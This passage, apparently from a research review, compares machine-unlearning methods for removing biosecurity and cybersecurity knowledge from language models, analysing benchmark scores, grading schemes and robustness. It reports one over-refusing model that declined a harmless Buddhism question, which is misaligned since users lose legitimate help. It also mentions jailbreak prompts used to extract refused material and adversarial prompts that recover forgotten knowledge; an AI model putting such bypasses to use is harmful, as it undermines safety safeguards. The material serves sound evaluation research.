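U = ¼ · MMLU + ¼ · AGIEval + ½ · MT-Bench/10

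The original model scores 0, and a model whose biosecurity accuracy falls to chance without losing anything else scores 1. MT-Bench gets half the weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency.

RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. The original model's general ability is ¼ × 0.64 + ¼ × 0.41 + ½ × 0.78, or about 0.65. After RMU it is ¼ × 0.59 + ¼ × 0.42 + ½ × 0.68, or about 0.59, a loss of 0.06. RMU's score is therefore (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45, or 0.84.

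The next table gives the results for each method's best checkpoint, with accuracies as fractions. The last column is recalculated with MMLU as the only measure of general ability. The bottom row shows what a model that had lost every ability would score, using the guessing levels Che and colleagues give for each test.

| Method | Biosecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench/10 | AGIEval | Unlearning score | Score with MMLU only |
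|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
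| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

Six methods have unlearning scores between 0.73 and 0.96, while GradDiff and TAR score little better than random guessing. This gap is not visible in the biosecurity column, where all eight methods end between 0.24 and 0.32 and GradDiff ranks second. GradDiff's MT-Bench grade is 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Che and colleagues examined the GradDiff and TAR models by hand and concluded that their main problem was poor fluency.

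Among the six better methods, similar scores can come from different trade-offs. PB&J scores 0.85 and RMU scores 0.84. PB&J leaves general ability almost unchanged, but biosecurity accuracy stays six points above chance. RMU brings biosecurity accuracy within a point of chance but loses about six points of general ability. The formula weights a point of biosecurity accuracy and a point of general ability equally. A company worried about bioweapons might well prefer RMU, while one whose users mostly want a good assistant might prefer PB&J.

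### GradDiff and TAR without the fluency test

With MMLU as the only measure of general ability, GradDiff's score rises from 0.17 to 0.73 and TAR's from 0.09 to 0.71. GradDiff would then match RMU+LAT's score under the full formula, although a model trained with GradDiff can hardly write a sentence. The other six methods' scores change by no more than 0.05, and their order stays almost the same. GradDiff and TAR therefore score low almost entirely because of MT-Bench, which accounts for about 86% of each method's measured loss in general ability.

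How much weight to give MT-Bench is a matter of judgement. If the remaining weight is split evenly between MMLU and AGIEval, each additional 0.1 of weight on MT-Bench lowers GradDiff's score by about 0.12 and RMU+LAT's by less than 0.01. With no weight on MT-Bench, the two methods are practically tied at 0.77 and 0.78. Any substantial weight puts GradDiff well behind, and fluency probably matters in every use of a chat model.

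Some of the damage does show up in the MMLU scores. GradDiff loses 12 points and TAR loses 10, or 31% and 26% of the original model's margin over guessing. But both models could still rank the right answer letter first fairly often. The recalculated scores in the last column also use the checkpoints that Che and colleagues chose with the full formula. Choosing checkpoints by MMLU alone could only have raised those scores.

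The checkpoints also suggest that stopping GradDiff earlier would not have been enough. A checkpoint that had lowered biosecurity accuracy by only ten points, with no other damage, would have scored 0.22. The best of the eight scored 0.17, so GradDiff must have started to damage the model's fluency before biosecurity accuracy fell, or soon after. A different balance between the two losses might have helped, since Che and colleagues gave the unlearning term, which has no minimum, a coefficient of 14. Using Wikitext as the retain set cannot fully explain the damage, because the other methods used it too, and all of them except TAR kept an MT-Bench grade of at least 6.8.

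TAR may have been at a disadvantage because Che and colleagues trained it for 200 outer steps with 16 steps of simulated fine-tuning in each, far fewer of both than its inventors had used. But they also tested the inventors' released model as a ninth TAR candidate, and their best TAR result is close to the inventors' own scores on biosecurity and MMLU. The inventors did not report an MT-Bench grade for that model, so the collapse in conversation is consistent with their published results, and shortened training is probably not the whole explanation.

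### Other measures of general ability

The results for some of the better methods also depend on the test. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, measured the same eight methods with tinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU. Like Che and colleagues, they found that GradDiff and TAR had lost general ability, but they also found losses for RepNoise and RMU+LAT, and little or no loss for RMU. In Che and colleagues' table, RepNoise, RMU+LAT and RMU are within a point of each other on the full MMLU. The shorter test has a larger sampling error, which may fully explain the disagreement.

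A model can score well on MT-Bench and still be damaged. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr released by each method's inventors. Their biosecurity scores were indistinguishable, at 30.4% and 29.8%, each with a standard error of 1.3 points. To look for side effects, McKinney and colleagues took the original Zephyr's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions and measured how far each unlearned model's word-by-word predictions differed from the original's. ELM changed the predictions somewhat more than RMU on average (0.067 against 0.053), and in a different pattern.

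RMU barely changed most answers but produced gibberish when asked to summarise a passage about smallpox or Ebola. ELM slightly changed nearly all answers and did much worse at programming. When asked to find the entry point of a five-line C program, it gave a fun fact about the discovery of a black hole. Its MT-Bench grade was still only 0.3 points below the original model's. That version of ELM had unlearned cybersecurity as well as biosecurity, which could explain its trouble with code. The ELM model in Che and colleagues' table may therefore not have the same fault, but if it did, the unlearning score would not clearly show it.

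McKinney and colleagues made these measurements to promote their own method, K-FADE, which scored 30.1% on biosecurity and changed the predictions least (0.029). K-FADE changes the weights to make the forget texts less likely while altering the model's predictions on the retain texts as little as possible. This makes it particularly likely to do well on a measure of changed predictions.

### Sampling error and the choice of checkpoint

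An unpaired test can distinguish two models near chance on biosecurity only if they differ by about 3.4 points. Dividing by 0.45 converts this to roughly 0.08 in the unlearning score, before adding any error from the other tests. RR and ELM are therefore tied for first, and PB&J, RMU and RepNoise are also too close to separate. RMU+LAT trails PB&J and RMU by more than 0.08, so at least part of the ranking probably reflects real differences.

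RR leads RMU by 0.12, although both have the same biosecurity score. Four fifths of the lead comes from MT-Bench, where RR scores 7.6 and RMU scores 6.8. When McKinney and colleagues ran MT-Bench five times on each of their models, the standard errors were 0.03 to 0.07 points, so chance variation between runs cannot explain a gap of 0.8. The choice of questions could still explain some of it.

The table reports each method's best checkpoint out of eight, chosen by the same score, which makes every method look slightly better than it is. If a method's eight checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 0.04 too high on average. The real exaggeration is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same questions right. It affects all eight methods, so it matters more for the scores themselves than for the ranking.

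Tuning has a larger effect. ELM's inventors had already applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported 32.2% on biosecurity and 61.6% on MMLU. Che and colleagues' version scored 24% and 59%, so it lost considerably more biosecurity knowledge and somewhat more general ability. The MMLU-only score is 0.80 for the inventors' version and 0.91 for Che and colleagues'. That gap is as large as the one between RR and RepNoise. Some of it may come from the training texts, since the inventors removed cybersecurity knowledge at the same time. Still, another round of tuning could plausibly reorder the six better methods, so their current order should not be given much weight.

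### The team's own methods, and what it did not test

Che and colleagues were not neutral about four of the eight methods, which members of their team had helped to develop. Rohit Gandikota is the lead author of the ELM paper, and Domenic Rosati is the lead author of the RepNoise paper. Stephen Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped to develop RMU+LAT. Che and colleagues cite PB&J as the work of an anonymous author, but Jang and colleagues credit it to a group that includes Lev McKinney, another member of Che's team.

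The team does not appear to have favoured its own methods. RR, from a different group, scored highest, and the team's own RMU+LAT scored lowest of the six methods that worked. But the two methods that failed, GradDiff and TAR, both came from outside the team, so nobody on it had an inventor's knowledge of which settings matter and what a bad run looks like. This could be important for TAR, since Lee and colleagues also failed to find settings that left a model with reasonable general ability.

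The comparison also covers only one model, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. For Llama they set RMU's retain weight to 90, far from both weights Li and colleagues used in CUT for Zephyr and Yi. A ranking on one model partly reflects how easy it was to fit each method's settings to that model.

Biosecurity is also the easier of the two usual subjects, because its forget texts are closer to the test questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge may need different treatment. McKinney and colleagues, for example, used only Wikitext as the retain set for biosecurity but added ordinary programming texts for cybersecurity. Che and colleagues' results therefore do not show which of the eight methods would work best for cybersecurity.

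The team made one check on whether the biosecurity questions measure anything beyond performance on WMDP itself. It compared WMDP scores with scores on a test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with two researchers among the authors. Across the 65 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.64, so models that did worse on one test tended to do worse on the other. That agreement may partly come from models such as GradDiff's, which would do badly on any test that required a coherent answer. The 65 models are also mostly successive checkpoints of the same eight methods, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

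## Twelve methods judged on free-text answers as well as multiple choice

Che and colleagues had their unlearned models write answers to ordinary requests, but measured forgetting only by which answer letter a model ranked highest. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve methods on the biosecurity questions, using both multiple choice and written answers. The study first appeared as a preprint, and a revised version is due at WSDM, a computer science conference, in 2027. Some methods with nearly the same forget score produced very different models.

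### How the team trained the twelve models

Every model started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as in Che and colleagues' comparison. The forget set was again WMDP's biology papers, and the retain set was Wikitext. Fan and colleagues sort the methods into three families by what the forget loss does.

| What the forget loss does | Methods |
|---|---|
| Drives predictions away from the original model's | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
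| Disrupts internal activations | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Trains a replacement answer, usually a refusal | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP |

NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM are designed to make NPO's forgetting last. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) computes each update at slightly shifted weights where forgetting is weakest, so that small later changes to the weights undo less of it. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty computed on another task, here GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so that later training on unrelated tasks undoes less of the forgetting.

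Training lasted 125 steps with four passages each, or 500 passages. The team searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and retain weights from 1 to 5. For NPO, SimNPO, DPO and IDK+AP, it also searched values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. For methods that Che and colleagues had already tuned, such as RMU, TAR and ELM, it reused their settings. This saved work and probably avoided some badly tuned baselines, but the two comparisons are not fully independent, because a setting that suited RMU unusually well in the first study probably did so in the second.

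Members of the team had developed three of the twelve methods. Chongyu Fan led the work on SimNPO and NPO+SAM, and Changsheng Wang led the work on NPO+IRM.

### The entailment score

Fan and colleagues score written answers using a second model trained on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. This second model takes the unlearned model's answer as the premise and the correct answer as the hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The entailment score is the share of pairs labelled entailment, so a low score is meant to indicate successful forgetting.

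The model still sees the four options in what the team calls open question answering. The prompt begins with two examples of the required format, such as "C. tiger", to keep the model's answers within those options. A model that knows no biology but follows the format would therefore score about 0.25 by guessing.

The next table gives the entailment scores of the original model and six of the unlearned models. The ranges are 95% intervals for sampling error, assuming each score covers all 1,273 biosecurity questions.

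| Model | Entailment score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.35–0.41 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.22–0.26 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.14–0.18 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01–0.03 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Guessing in the right format | 0.25 | 0.23–0.27 |

The original model scores 0.70, almost the same as its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, as expected of a model that writes out the option it prefers. NPO, SimNPO and TAR score far below chance, so they must be failing to give a usable answer on nearly every question, either because they refuse or because they can no longer write one. Ignorance of biology can't explain scores this low, because a model that guessed on every question would get about 318 right.

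Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. DPO's 0.24 would fit a model that has lost all its knowledge and guesses every time. It would also fit a model that refuses two thirds of the questions and answers the rest as well as the original, and such a model might have lost nothing. RMU's 0.16 would fit a model that guesses on 64% of the questions and writes something unusable on the others. It would also fit one that still knows some answers but writes unusable text more often. Only ELM's score is clearly above guessing, so the ELM model must still know some of the answers.

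One of the team's examples shows what unusable text looks like. The question asks about a risk of obtaining virions (complete virus particles) when synthesising the genome of an RNA virus, and the correct option is "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". In the multiple-choice test, the NPO and RMU models both wrongly chose option D, so both counted as having forgotten. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string of characters. The RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone", which uses English words but also makes no sense as an answer.

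The entailment score can detect knowledge that a refusal-trained model still includes in its written answers, but it also gives a perfect score to a model that has lost the ability to write. Counting the answers that name any option would help to separate forgetting from damage, because the entailment score on those answers alone could then be compared with chance.

### What happens to the four answer letters

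Fan and colleagues also compared the logits of the letters A to D with those of the four most likely next tokens in the original, NPO and RMU models. NPO pushes the logits of all four letters close to zero and makes them nearly equal. The NPO model's most likely tokens have much higher logits than those of the other two models, but they are meaningless fragments like those in its written answer.

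Only differences between logits affect the model's output, so a logit of zero is low here because other tokens have much higher logits. If the four answer letters had logits near 0 and one meaningless fragment had a logit of 20, the model would write any given letter about twice in a billion attempts. NPO's forget score depends only on those four letters, so it comes from tiny differences between tokens that the model would almost never produce.

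RMU leaves the logits of the answer letters in roughly the same range as in the original model but changes which letter has the highest. This is less destructive, since the letters remain plausible outputs. The overall distribution of logits does not show whether the preferred letter varies from question to question or is nearly always the same.

Moving the correct answers can distinguish these cases. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on models unlearned by three methods, including gradient ascent and GradDiff. Where the correct answer had been option A, they moved it to D. GradDiff's accuracy fell from 24% to zero, although the model itself had not changed. It had been producing almost identical gibberish for every question, with a slight preference for the letter A, so its original 24% was the share of questions for which A was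 correct.

### General ability in writing and in multiple choice

Fan and colleagues measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MathQA (math word problems). They also used two tests that require written answers, GSM8K and IFEval (instruction following).

The written tests separate the methods more clearly. According to the team, NPO is similar to RMU on the multiple-choice tests but far worse on the written ones. TAR also does much worse than RMU on the written tests. DPO, which trains refusals, stays close to the original model on GSM8K and IFEval, so this approach may have an advantage there, even though its MMLU score is no better than those of the methods that lower the likelihood of the forget texts. NPO+IRM may have an unfair advantage on GSM8K because its penalty uses 48 problems from that dataset at every training step.

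The team claims that NPO and RMU are similar on multiple choice, but one of its own tables gives MMLU scores of 0.46 for NPO and 0.60 for RMU. Llama's original score was about 0.64, so RMU keeps roughly 90% of the margin over guessing and NPO only 54%. The claim may refer to the average of the three multiple-choice tests, where the 14-point gap on MMLU would shrink to less than five points if the two models tied on TruthfulQA and MathQA. Even so, the MMLU score alone shows that NPO did serious damage. The written tests show how severe the damage was, but the team overstates how much of it the multiple-choice tests missed.

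The same result appeared in a more extreme form on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, so the collapse is not specific to Llama. NPO and RMU reached similar forget scores, but the RMU version solved 90% of the GSM8K problems and the NPO version solved practically none.

How much NPO harms a model's other abilities seems to depend on what it has to remove. When Yuan and colleagues used NPO to make a model forget real people, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only about six points. Liao and colleagues used it to remove 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors and measured 44% on GSM8K, close to RMU's 47%. Both forget sets consisted of short questions and answers, while the WMDP texts are passages from scientific papers. These passages share far more vocabulary and structure with other writing, so making them improbable may do more harm. The amount of training and the value of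 β also differed, and either could explain part of the contrast.

### Compressed models and hostile prompts

The MMLU scores of 0.46 and 0.60 come from an experiment on quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Many slightly different weights then round to the same value. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, the rounding may cancel the change and bring the knowledge back.

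Compressing the models to 4-bit weights did not restore the forgotten knowledge on WMDP. NPO's biosecurity accuracy stayed at 28%, and RMU's went from 27% to 26%. RMU's MMLU score fell from 60% to 56%, while NPO's did not change. On the books part of MUSE, however, compression raised NPO's score for remembering the forgotten books from 2 to 30. RMU's score there fell from 24 to 8, but its score on the books it was supposed to remember also fell, from 60 to 26, so compression had mostly made the model worse overall.

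Fan and colleagues conclude that unlearning generally survives compression better when it removes knowledge, as in WMDP, than when it removes particular texts. They tested only one benchmark of each kind, which is thin evidence for a general rule. NPO may simply have moved the weights further on WMDP, which would fit both the damage to MMLU and the lack of any recovery.

The team also searched automatically for prompts that would raise biosecurity accuracy again. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO resisted these prompts better than the activation methods. Damage to the models may explain this too, since Fan and colleagues suspect that models that can hardly write are also less able to output knowledge they still have. Among the methods trained on replacement answers, ELM barely resisted the prompts, while IDK+AP kept almost all of its effect.

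### RMU has the best overall balance

To compare the methods overall, the preprint measures forgetting by the mean of multiple-choice accuracy and the entailment score, and general ability by the mean of the multiple-choice and written tests. The conference version instead ranks the methods on each measure and averages the ranks. RMU achieves the best balance between forgetting and general ability. In the preprint, the activation methods generally do best, followed by the refusal methods and then the methods that lower likelihood. DPO is the best of the refusal methods, and SimNPO is the best of those that lower likelihood.

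Averaging the accuracy and entailment scores rewards gibberish. NPO's 0.28 for accuracy and 0.02 for entailment average to 0.15, while RMU's 0.27 and 0.16 average to 0.22. NPO therefore appears to forget more, but only because it fails to write answers. Averaging ranks prevents one extreme score from dominating but ignores the size of the gaps. SimNPO's two-point lead over NPO on entailment and DPO's 14-point lead over ELM could each count as a single place.

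Both weaknesses should make RMU's first place more credible, at least against NPO and SimNPO. The entailment score favours models that cannot write, so RMU needed a higher score on general ability to rank first. The team also had no obvious reason to favour RMU over its own SimNPO. SimNPO's lead author chose the search ranges, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain its result. However, the search did not try β above 0.1, and at such low values SimNPO behaves much like plain gradient ascent, so a wider search might improve its result.

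RMU's lead still depends on how heavily forgetting is weighted against general ability. DPO might be the better choice for a company that wanted a model to refuse politely and otherwise behave normally, as long as nobody could bypass the refusals.

### Agreement and disagreement with the eight-method comparison

The two comparisons share six methods and agree on most of them. For RMU, Che and colleagues measured 26% on biosecurity and 59% on MMLU, and Fan and colleagues measured 27% and 60%. Because the second team reused the first team's settings, this mainly confirms that those settings give nearly the same results when another team runs them. It is weaker evidence that RMU would still perform best if two teams tuned it separately.

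Both studies also found that TAR badly damages a model's writing. Che and colleagues saw this in MT-Bench, and Fan and colleagues in GSM8K, IFEval and the empty entailment score. GradDiff did poorly in the first study for the same reason, and in the second it belongs to the family of methods that damages writing most. Neither study found much benefit from adding LAT to RMU. In the first, the combination removed less knowledge than RMU alone, and in the second it was not consistently more resistant to attack. Fan and colleagues think LAT protects the model only against changes very close to those used in training. When they plotted how the forget loss varies around each model's final weights, the surface was smooth for TAR and irregular for RMU+LAT.

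Che and colleagues ranked RR first, well ahead of RMU, but Fan and colleagues rated RMU above RR. The choice of tests may explain the difference, since most of RR's lead in the first study came from MT-Bench, which Fan and colleagues did not use.

The disagreement over ELM is larger. Che and colleagues found that it lowered biosecurity accuracy to 24%, the best result among their eight methods, and ranked it a close second overall. Fan and colleagues found that the refusal family, in which they include ELM, caused much less forgetting on multiple choice than the other two families. ELM's entailment score of 0.38 means that the model kept about 29% of the original model's margin over guessing, assuming it always answered in the right format.

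ELM may have had less training in the second study. Che and colleagues used 1,600 forget passages and reported the best of eight checkpoints. If Fan and colleagues' limit of 125 steps, with four passages per step, applied to ELM, they trained it on less than a third as many passages. Experience may also have mattered, because ELM's lead author was on Che's team. However, even the ELM inventors' own version had forgotten less than the version Che's team trained.

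The prompt may also contribute to the disagreement, since the entailment test adds two worked examples before each question and ELM seems unusually sensitive to such changes. In Che and colleagues' tests, the most effective adversarial prompt raised ELM's biosecurity accuracy from 24% to 38%, the largest rise for any of the eight methods. RMU's rose from 26% to 34% and RR's only from 26% to 28%. The prompt can explain only part of the disagreement, though, because two harmless examples are much milder than a prompt designed to recover knowledge, and ELM's family had already done poorly on the ordinary multiple-choice test.

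Che and colleagues released their checkpoints, so anyone could settle much of this by running the entailment test on their ELM model. A score near 0.25 would suggest that the second team trained ELM too little, while a score near 0.38 would suggest that the first team's test missed knowledge the model still had.

### A grader that rewards refusals

Liao and colleagues also grade written answers, but their standard is that an unlearned model should recognise a forbidden subject and explain why it will not discuss it. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), directly trains the model to do this. For each forget text, a DeepSeek reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning and a polite refusal that offers other topics. The model being unlearned is trained to reproduce both, with GradDiff's loss added at a weight of 0.1 to suppress the underlying knowledge.

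A DeepSeek model then grades the answers from 0 to 10. The forgetting score is the average of three grades, for avoiding the subject ("relevance"), refusing clearly and suggesting something else to discuss. The general ability score is the average of three grades on MMLU questions, for readability, answering the question specifically and logic. The table shows both averages for biosecurity unlearning on Zephyr-7B next to the standard scores in percent. Li and colleagues measured the original model's standard scores.

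| Method | Graded forgetting | Biosecurity accuracy | Graded general ability | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 63.7 | 4.2 | 58.1 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 26.9 |
| NPO | 0.1 | 26.6 | 1.1 | 23.2 |
| IDK | 2.3 | 39.3 | 1.7 | 31.9 |
| RMU | 1.9 | 31.2 | 6.5 | 57.1 |
| TRU | 7.0 | 32.7 | 4.2 | 45.8 |

TRU leads by a wide margin on graded forgetting but not on anything else. Its biosecurity accuracy is 1.5 points higher than RMU's, a difference within sampling error, but its MMLU score is 11 points lower. On cybersecurity, accuracy is again nearly level, at 28.9% for TRU and 28.2% for RMU, but TRU's MMLU score is 13 points lower.

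The grading criteria explain most of TRU's lead. They closely match the instructions that Liao and colleagues gave DeepSeek for writing the training answers, which were to refuse, avoid the content of the question and offer a constructive alternative. A model that had never learned virology would probably answer incorrectly, and it would score almost nothing for refusing or redirecting. The grades therefore measure how well a model has learned a style of refusal, which may be valuable to users but is little evidence of what knowledge the model retains.

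NPO's gibberish counts as almost perfect forgetting in the entailment test but almost complete failure under this grading. The two studies therefore rank NPO and RMU in opposite orders on forgetting in written answers, although NPO produces gibberish in both. The grader's definition of relevance rewards saying little or nothing about the subject, so gibberish should arguably have earned a high grade, but GradDiff's output received zero.

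Liao and colleagues report that TRU lowers graded general ability by only 3.9%, but this figure averages scores that moved in opposite directions. In the biosecurity experiment, readability rose from 5.5 to 7.1, while specificity fell from 3.5 to 2.6 and logic from 3.6 to 2.9. After TRU, the model writes more readable answers that address the questions less well, which fits its 12-point loss on MMLU.

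When the team removed the reasoning and trained only on the refusals, graded forgetting rose further, to 9.0, but the specificity grade on ordinary questions fell to 0.15. When asked about a term in Tendai Buddhism, this version refused, claiming that the text contained sensitive biological information. The reasoning evidently helps the model tell forbidden questions from harmless ones, and this result is the best evidence for TRU's central idea. It also confirms that a model can get excellent grades for forgetting by refusing almost everything.

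A second grader does not solve this, because it used the same criteria as the first. The team had a Qwen model repeat some of the grading on TOFU, and TRU's averages changed by less than 0.6 points, which makes a bias peculiar to DeepSeek less likely.

RMU's row in the table may combine standard scores from one model with grades from others. The team lists RMU's MMLU score as exactly 57.1% for both biosecurity and cybersecurity, which suggests a single model, but its average grade on the MMLU questions is 6.5 in one case and 3.6 in the other. The standard scores also match those that Li and colleagues published for their own RMU model.

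Written answers can also mislead people who read them without checking the facts. Liao and colleagues translated some questions into Spanish and found that the NPO and RMU models produced fluent text again, which they interpret as a leak of the forgotten knowledge. But when they asked the NPO model in Spanish about bacterial secretion systems, it produced a story about a woman having surgery for tumours. When asked where one cannot buy laboratory equipment, the RMU model wrote about health departments in New York. These examples show that the gibberish depends on the language of the question, but neither answer contains the requested knowledge.

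## What other teams get when they rerun the same methods

The two large comparisons share many settings, so their agreement does not show that other teams would get the same results with their own tuning. Several of the same methods have also been trained by other teams, usually as baselines for a new idea, and these runs show how much a method's scores depend on who trains it.

Some apparent reruns involve no training. A team can download a model that has already been through unlearning and score it again, which tests the scoring procedure but not the method. Finding out whether the method works for other teams requires a new training run from the original model.

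### Scoring a released model again

Li and colleagues reported that their RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on biosecurity, 28.2% on cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU. McKinney and colleagues later tested the released model and got 30.4% on biosecurity.

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, also tested the model, using a chat format and instructing it to answer with a single letter. In their single-turn baseline tests, it scored 31.0% on biosecurity, 31.6% on cybersecurity and 54.3% on MMLU.

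The lower MMLU score comes from the chat format. The original Zephyr also scores lower in that format, at 55.2% instead of 58.1%, so both teams find that RMU lowers the score by about one point. On cybersecurity, the chat format lowers the original model's score by a point but raises the RMU model's by more than three. The RMU model keeps 17% of Zephyr's margin over chance on cybersecurity by Li and colleagues' scores, and 37% by Pan and Wang's. Changing the prompt therefore shifts the RMU model's score by more than the one- or two-point leads over RMU that the inventors of OFMU and KUDA reported on the same subject and model.

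### RMU trained again

Results from new training runs of RMU mostly agree. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr using WMDP's own forget texts, as a baseline for their work on random noise. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five different forget sets, and the table gives their result for WMDP's own texts. The teams of Li, Dang, Fang, Che and Fan all used Wikitext as the retain set.

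| Team | Base model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 28.0 | 28.6 | 57.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26 | not removed | 59 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27 | not removed | 60 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |

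The three Zephyr runs differ by at most 3.2 points on biosecurity, which sampling error could explain, and by at most a point on the other two tests. The exceptions are the 40.9% that Wang and colleagues got on Zephyr and the 36.5% that Fang and colleagues got on Qwen3-8B. Poor tuning is a plausible explanation for both.

RMU reduces general knowledge more on Llama than on Zephyr, lowering MMLU by four or five points instead of one. The loss on Llama can be smaller, though. Pan and Wang tested a released RMU version of Llama that had lost only two points and scored 27.2% on biosecurity. In another run, Xu and colleagues saw a loss of one point when they changed only the forget texts.

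### RMU with different forget texts

Xu and colleagues asked whether a team could generate a forget set automatically instead of having experts collect one. In their method, BiForget, the model that will undergo unlearning writes the texts itself. It lists topics within the subject and writes questions, answers and short explanations about them. Jailbreak prompts then draw out material it would normally refuse to produce. BiForget also keeps question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, which suggests it has memorised them.

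They compared the result with WMDP's texts and with three sets built using an earlier team's procedures. One set consists of textbook chapters written by an outside language model, one starts from keywords, and one relies on filtering. The table shows how RMU affected Llama with each dataset, averaged over five runs.

| Forget texts | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
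| None (original model) | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 | 73.1 |
| WMDP's own | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 | 72.6 |
| BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 | 72.6 |
| Textbook | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 | 71.5 |
| Keyword | 70.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Filter | 55.8 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 72.2 |

With the keyword texts, RMU removed almost no biosecurity knowledge. With the filtered texts, it removed almost no cybersecurity knowledge and still lowered the MMLU score by 14 points. The textbook chapters produced real forgetting but lowered MMLU by 19 points. Textbook prose on biology and computing probably resembles MMLU's academic questions, so RMU may have disrupted the model's answers to those as well. GSM8K's school mathematics looks quite different from that prose, and scores on it hardly changed.

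Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ELM and OBLIVIATE, which were at least as sensitive as RMU. Across the three methods and the three borrowed recipes, biosecurity accuracy stayed above 55% in eight of the nine cases, all except RMU with the textbook chapters.

It is hard to tell in advance which texts will work. Xu and colleagues measured how close each set was to its subject and how varied it was, but neither measure explains the results on biosecurity. The keyword texts were about as close to the subject as WMDP's papers (a distance of 44.1 against 44.4) and somewhat more varied, yet RMU ended at 70% with one set and 28% with the other.

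The BiForget result also suggests that RMU can do well without the papers that experts used to write the WMDP questions, some of which are in WMDP's own forget set. The BiForget texts exclude those papers by design, and using them lowered biosecurity accuracy just as far with less than half as much text. Their question-and-answer form may have helped, since Lee and colleagues also got better results on Gemma after rewriting the papers as questions and answers.

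BiForget did less well on cybersecurity, particularly with ELM, which left accuracy at 33.9%, compared with 27.1% when it used WMDP's texts. Xu and colleagues think Llama knows too little about the subject to write a good description of what it should forget.

Xu and colleagues had an interest in the rival recipes doing badly. Settings that suit biomedical papers also may not suit generated text, so more tuning might have fixed some of the failures. Still, the experiment shows that RMU's near-chance scores depend on a suitable forget set as well as on the method. A developer who wants to remove a subject that WMDP does not cover would have to build such a set first.

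### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive RMU because ordinary RMU worked less well in a model's middle and later layers. They reported that scaling the target to the size of the original activation made unlearning effective at most layers and significantly improved on earlier methods without extra computation.

In the later work on random noise, which has the same lead author, RMU and Adaptive RMU were both trained at layer 7 of Zephyr. Adaptive RMU scored 29.4% on biosecurity, 27.9% on cybersecurity and 56.6% on MMLU, compared with 28.0%, 28.6% and 57.0% for RMU. These differences are all within sampling error, so the adaptive target brought no visible gain at a layer where RMU already works. The claim about later layers may still be right, since this comparison did not test them.

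Later work by Dang and colleagues makes Adaptive RMU's advantage in deeper layers less useful. Steering a deeper layer takes a larger target, and they found that larger targets make the model easier to disturb. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a two-word phrase typical of the forget texts. The correct answer was still there, so the questions should, if anything, have become easier, but accuracy fell from 57.0% to 52.7% after RMU and from 56.6% to 49.3% after Adaptive RMU. They therefore recommend steering early layers, where Adaptive RMU helps least.

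### NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff on the same base model

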